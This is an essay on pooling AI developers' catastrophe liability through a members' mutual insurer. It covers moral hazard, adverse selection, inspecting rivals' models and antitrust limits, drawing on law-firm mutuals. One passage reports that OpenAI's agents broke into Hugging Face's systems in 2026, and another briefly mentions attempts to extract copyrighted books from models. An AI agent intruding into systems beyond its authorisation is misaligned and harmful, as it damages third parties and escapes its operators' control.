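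A $100 billion loss would use up almost half of the money Anthropic has raised and not yet spent. Five rich developers could in principle split the loss and pay $20 billion each, but for OpenAI that would equal almost its whole operating loss for 2025, and the payment would fall due when investors were most worried about AI. Trout and colleagues expect the state to cover most losses above about $50 billion.

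Direct damage is also only part of the cost, and most people who lost work in the economic slowdown that followed would have no one to sue. The attacks of September 2001 fit this pattern on a smaller scale. Trout and colleagues estimate that they cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including about $56 billion for the lives and property lost.

Insurance may also cover only a small part of what victims lose. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout and colleagues put US losses at tens of billions of dollars, while early estimates of insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. Estimates for a catastrophic cyberattack differ in the same way. One 2023 study that Trout lists put the insured US loss in a 1-in-250 year at $30 billion, and another put the economic loss over five years from a chosen scenario at $1.1 trillion.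 Before choosing a limit, a mutual's founders would need to know whether the figure they were using measured insured or economic losses.

A disaster like the COVID-19 pandemic would be even larger. Trout and colleagues put the pandemic's direct health-related cost to the United States at more than $10 trillion, which is 5,000 times the limit of the hypothetical policy.

No insurer can cover human extinction, but Trout and colleagues think insuring smaller disasters could reduce the risk of it if the same failures lead to both. For example, a developer that secured its models against theft to lower its premium would also make it harder for a thief to cause a far worse disaster with them.

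The premium would reflect only a small part of the expected loss from a catastrophe. If a $100 billion disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, its average cost would be $100 million a year. A mutual with a $2 billion limit would need to charge only $2 million a year to cover its share. For extinction, it would charge at most the price of a $2 billion claim that it would never have to pay.

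## Would member-owners restrain one another?

A $2 billion policy would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe, so the case for an AI mutual depends heavily on whether it would make catastrophes less likely. Trout and Friedman expect developers that pay for one another's accidents to inspect each other, agree on standards and share safety research. But the owners could also misuse the mutual by charging themselves too little, defending the industry's existing habits and spending its money fighting the people they had harmed.

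### What a member gains from taking care

Sharing a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and a safeguard that costs $5 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $10 million of damage a year on average, but a developer that shares its losses may not keep the whole saving.

| Who pays for the loss | Developer's average yearly saving | Does the safeguard pay for itself? |
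|---|---|---|
| The developer alone, if it can afford $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Five members, in equal shares | $2 million | No |
| The developer pays the first $1 billion, and all five share the rest | $6 million | Yes |
| Five members, in equal shares, and all five buy the safeguard | $10 million | Yes |

Under a commercial policy with a fixed premium, the safeguard would save the developer nothing until the insurer noticed it and cut the price. In a five-member mutual it would save the developer $2 million, and in a mutual of 200 only $50,000. The five members could agree that everyone must buy the safeguard. But a member that secretly broke the agreement would keep the $5 million the safeguard costs and lose only the $2 million saving, so the agreement works only if the others can check.

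*Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model of families and friends who help one another on top of ordinary insurance. The help is beneficial if they can observe each other's care perfectly, but if they know no more than the insurer does, it is harmful and crowds out insurance. AI developers understand the technology better than any insurer, but they can't infer from that what precautions a particular rival takes.

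Some historical evidence suggests that mutuals suit this problem. In *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, Smith and Stutzer (1995) used a formal model and evidence from the history of insurance to conclude that mutuals arose as an efficient response to moral hazard and to uncertainty about total losses. They also think that what insurers do not know about their customers explains mutuals' contracts better than conflicts between owners, managers and customers do. Their work explains why people form mutuals, not whether members then have fewer accidents.

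Owning their insurers did not by itself keep German miners honest. Their mutual associations insured them against accident, illness and old age, and sick pay tempted some to pretend to be ill. *Moral Hazard in a Mutual Health Insurance System*, by Guinnane and Streb, uses statistical models of the years 1867 to 1914 to show that the associations' controls were at best imperfect. AI developers would not fake a catastrophe for a payout, but they could hide how little they had done to prevent one.

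### Law firms that open their books to rivals

Many large American law firms let rivals examine their finances, strategic plans and possible malpractice claims. *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (Baker and Swedloff, 2017) found that about half of the 200 most profitable firms belonged to a malpractice mutual, although commercial insurers would have required less of them.

Baker and Swedloff interviewed 53 people, including brokers, underwriters and 16 lawyers who served as general counsel or deputy general counsel at their own firms. They found many interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, so the sample was not random, and it left out anyone who refused to talk. They sent drafts to some interviewees for correction. Interviews can show why firms join and how the mutuals work, but not whether members make fewer mistakes.

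The largest of these mutuals, the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS), had 213 member firms with 60,507 lawyers in January 2017. Each firm appoints a partner to pass on advice about avoiding claims. Committees of partners from member firms oversee underwriting, claims and loss prevention. MPC, a smaller mutual founded by San Francisco firms, has nine members, about as few as an AI mutual might have. It audits them every year, a process an outsider called "pretty intrusive".

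Many lawyers accept this scrutiny because they prefer their peers' supervision to an outside insurer's. One general counsel said of his firm's mutual, "we own it, and we direct it to do so." AI developers might tolerate inspectors for the same reason, but owners who direct inspectors can also tell them to be lenient.

Baker and Swedloff think mutuals seem more committed to preventing losses than commercial insurers, though commercial insurers have copied many of their services. Some of the difference may come from the kind of firm that joins. Temple Law School's *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance* describes large firms that want advice on preventing claims and do not need an insurer to force it on them. A study of American drivers that Trout cites separated the effect of who joins from the effect of monitoring. Safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a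 possible discount, and then became 30 percent safer still.

The sums at stake are much smaller for law firms. ALAS raised its largest policy from $75 million to $100 million in 2017, still a twentieth of the limit Trout proposes for an AI developer. Its members could also survive one another's mistakes, so the case provides little evidence of how rivals would behave if one of them caused a loss that threatened the whole group.

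### Fewer claims or fewer accidents?

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually make their customers safer. Trout cites their examples of insurers that undercharged to win business, failed to coordinate, or helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Trout summarises the sceptical case as the view that insurers' rules and inspections mostly offset the carelessness that insurance itself causes. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and a developers' mutual would be very specialised.

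More worryingly, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that after some attacks, lawyers supplied by cyber insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written report might help prove negligence. This reduced what the company owed in damages, but it also meant the company learned less about its own weaknesses. Schwarcz and Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer.

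An AI mutual would face the same temptation. If rival engineers reviewed an accident, they would write a report on what the developer had done wrong, and the victims' lawyers would want it. Members could avoid this by writing little down or by running the inquiry through their lawyers, but either approach would make the lessons harder to share. Many American states protect hospitals' internal peer reviews from use in malpractice suits. Lawmakers could do the same for AI, provided that victims kept another way to get the facts.

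#### Who would raise the standard?

Trout cautions that under negligence law, a monopoly insurer may gain from low industry standards. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster, and the $5 million safeguard would halve that chance. Together they would pay $25 million a year to prevent an expected $50 million of damage. Under strict liability, by contrast, the mutual's expected claims would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so it would want every developer to buy the safeguard.

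If courts judge negligence by comparing each developer with normal practice in the industry, nobody is negligent when nobody has the safeguard, and the mutual pays nothing. If one member buys it and courts start to treat it as normal practice, the other four become liable for expected damages of $80 million a year until they buy it too. Trout notes that a monopoly insurer might even oppose a customer that wanted to raise the standard, because that would increase what its other customers owed.

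The incentive is weaker than this example implies, because American courts can find a whole industry careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most tugs did not have them. Trout also thinks an insurer might accept higher standards if they predictably reduced losses, or if the risk was already very high. In favour of strict liability, he points out that after states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved in those years, so the insurers' work does not explain the whole decline.

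*The Dark Side of Insurance* raises a different concern, that insurers as a group may profit from keeping risks high because risk creates demand for their product. This applies less to a mutual, whose owners pay the premiums and would like them to fall. Insurance may also work better against very large accidents than small ones, since studies that Trout cites found that it sometimes increased small, frequent pollution but reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

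#### The temptation to charge too little

Members could also underprice their cover for years without noticing any harm. If five developers cut their premiums from $160 million each to $40 million, together they would save $600 million a year. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of a claim each year, the group would have about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.99⁵⁰). The board would probably take those ten years as proof that the lower price was right.

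Trout's "A" rating rule would help, but a rating agency would have no better data on AI catastrophes than the mutual did. Britannia's board had decades of claims data when it accepted a lower rating to keep shipowners' premiums down.

Insurers might also lobby to limit what their customers owe. Trout cites a study of the changes to American liability law in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign that insurers had influenced them. He adds that courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance. But AI developers have more at stake than most insurers, and a mutual would give them a shared budget and a common reason to lobby.

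### Who would join and who would leave

Developers would bring different risks to the pool because their safeguards differ. For example, Trout and colleagues describe attempts to extract copyrighted books from AI models, and the results varied widely even among models of similar age and ability.

One company may also sell several models with different abilities, so a mutual would have to assess each model and how widely customers use it. Tests like this one are also a poor guide to catastrophes. A model with weak safeguards may be unable to do much damage, while a more capable one with better safeguards may be able to shut down a power grid. Members could easily argue that the tests exaggerated their own risk.

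#### How a pool can lose its safest members

In a hypothetical example, five developers cannot agree on prices, so they split the cost equally. Each buys $2 billion of cover and will pay at most three times its own expected claims.

| Developer | Yearly chance of a full claim | Expected claims | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | $4 million | $12 million |
| B | 0.5% | $10 million | $30 million |
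| C | 1% | $20 million | $60 million |
| D | 2% | $40 million | $120 million |
| E | 3% | $60 million | $180 million |

An equal share of the total is $26.8 million, so A leaves. The share for the other four rises to $32.5 million, and B leaves. The remaining three stay and pay $40 million each. Through what economists call adverse selection, the mutual has lost its two most careful members, whose methods the others most needed to learn, while E pays less than the cost of its own risk.

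Compulsory insurance would keep A and B in the pool, but they would still be subsidising E. The mutual could instead offer a lower premium to any member that agreed to pay the first $500 million of its own losses. This offer would appeal more to careful developers than to careless ones, so a member's choice would reveal something about its risk. The arrangement would suit only companies that could be sure of having $500 million after a disaster.

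Law firms dealt with the problem mostly by choosing who could join their mutuals. ALAS reviews an applicant's management, claims history and approach to preventing losses, then charges every firm the same price per lawyer for the same cover. In its early years, though, it barred New York firms and charged Californian ones more. A senior broker told Baker and Swedloff that ALAS's most important reinsurer was behind these restrictions. Firms in both places responded by founding their own mutuals. In New York, 21 firms were ready to do so, but an AI developer that a mutual turned away might have nobody to join with.

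The smaller law mutuals adjust prices by giving rebates to members with few claims, at the expense of those with many. An AI mutual could not do this for catastrophes, because none of its members would have a claims record.

A rich developer could also leave easily. If inspectors told Anthropic to delay a model by three months, it could resign and rely on the more than $200 billion it has raised but not spent. The inspectors would have the most power over members that could not afford a disaster on their own, unless the law made membership or equivalent cover compulsory.

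#### Developers outside the pool

A start-up could not afford the same terms as the largest companies. A $160 million premium would be about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but more than five times what a company like Mistral earned in a year when Trout wrote. Scaling cover to a developer's activity would let small companies join, but their policies would pay less to the people those companies harmed.

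A mutual would find it harder to set premiums for open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models. Once people have copied a model, its developer cannot withdraw it, repair a fault in every copy or count how many people use it. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that insurers reassess a developer whenever it moves to open weights, starts a new frontier training run or finds that a model has abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. Members with closed models might want to charge an open-weight rival high premiums or keep it out, and it would be hard to tell how much of their motive was prudence and how much was competition.

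Chinese developers would probably stay outside an American mutual, and American victims would struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets in the United States. American companies could still use any Chinese model available for download. Members' premiums would drive few customers to such models, because a large developer could easily absorb the cost. Delays and restrictions on members' models would matter more, because a customer who could not get a feature from a member might download a model that had it. Members would then lose business without making the world much safer.

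### Inspecting a rival's models

Some lawmakers want hired auditors, rather than rivals, to inspect developers. Weil describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would check their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. Their certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from lawsuits.

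Unlike auditors under the federal bill, who would report to the government, a mutual's inspectors would report to a board of competitors. A developer would therefore have more reason to withhold details of its models, and the mutual might need those details to set a fair premium.

Suppose a member found a cheaper way to train its models. Inspectors would need to see its training records to judge whether the new method had weakened the safeguards, but a rival's engineer could copy the method from them. The member might agree to show only redacted records. The mutual would then have to set the premium without knowing whether the missing parts mattered.

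The members could hire outside inspectors who saw everything but gave the board only a score and a list of required repairs. This would protect secrets but sacrifice the mutual's main advantage, its members' understanding of the technology. A permanent staff of the members' former employees might be a reasonable compromise. ALAS relies on former law firm partners for its loss prevention work, but an engineer who had recently left one developer might not be welcome at another.

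Inspectors also need the power to act on what they find, and an insurer can refuse to renew a policy. Weil argues that insurers will judge developers more honestly than auditors whom developers choose and pay, because insurers lose their own money if they are wrong. He compares those auditors to the credit-rating agencies that competed for issuers' business before the 2008 financial crisis.

A mutual falls between Weil's two cases because it would have money at stake but belong to the companies it judged. A director who voted to punish a rival this year might expect the same treatment next year, which encourages leniency. Weil also accepts that insurers have little reason to price in losses far larger than they could pay, and wants public oversight of those risks.

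Trout mentions that liability can also deter insurers from inspecting thoroughly. Courts can hold them liable when they take on serious safety work for customers and do it badly. If the mutual's engineers approved a model that later caused a disaster, victims might sue the mutual itself for more than the policy limit. Lawmakers could remove that risk by directing all claims to the developer, as nuclear law directs them to the reactor owner.

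Inspection would still fill a gap in present rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* explains that these rules do not reliably ensure that companies report AI incidents or that independent experts investigate them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in 2026, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. A mutual could make reporting and independent investigation conditions of cover, including for near misses, so that it could learn from events that never led to claims.

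### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If five developers agreed not to release a model until all of them had tested it, the agreement might prevent a disaster, but it would also delay a product that customers wanted to buy.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from much of federal antitrust law where states regulate that business. Trout thinks a mutual would benefit from this exemption, but he notes that it does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. A Bermuda company that no American state supervised would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

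Courts read the McCarran-Ferguson Act's antitrust exemption for the "business of insurance" narrowly. They ask whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and involves only the insurance industry. Pooling claims data and setting premiums would probably qualify. A rule that no member may train a model above a certain size probably would not, even if it were written into an insurance policy, because it would govern competition between AI companies. A requirement to repair a security flaw before renewal falls somewhere between these cases.

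The Supreme Court considered boycotts in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), a case about changes that insurers sought to liability policies in the 1980s. Insurers may jointly insist on particular terms of cover, but they may not refuse unrelated business to make anyone accept those terms. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other AI developers. If they belonged to the mutual and jointly refused to rent to a company that rejected the mutual's safety rules, they would risk a boycott claim.

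On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers must prove that an agreement existed, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. Members of a mutual would have signed a contract, so plaintiffs could skip that step and argue that its terms were unlawful.

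Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge companies' plans. Trout thinks the government could encourage a mutual simply by signalling that it would not challenge one. Neither a letter nor a signal would stop private customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did. Only a statute could reliably prevent such suits, and Congress would have to decide which agreements to cover.

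The mutual could also reduce the danger by limiting what members learn about one another. Weil's triggers for reassessment would require a developer to tell its insurer about new training runs and releases, which are plans that competitors should not share. The mutual could show these plans to its staff but not to its directors. Rivals would then find it harder to coordinate their products, but the directors would be less able to judge the staff's work.

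Fear of antitrust suits has not stopped developers from talking. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body even before Amodei called for companies to coordinate testing and auditing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) appeared three days before the subscribers sued. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, Rosario (2026) reports that two months after the suit, the chief scientist proposed that companies agree to limits on developing more powerful models. Such an agreement would go considerably further than anything a mutual would need.

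The standards body would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed a July proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could set common tests without raising $2 billion, but it would not pay victims. A mutual could require its members to pass those tests, much as the reactor owners' mutual requires membership of INPO. Its board would then have less power to lower its members' standards.
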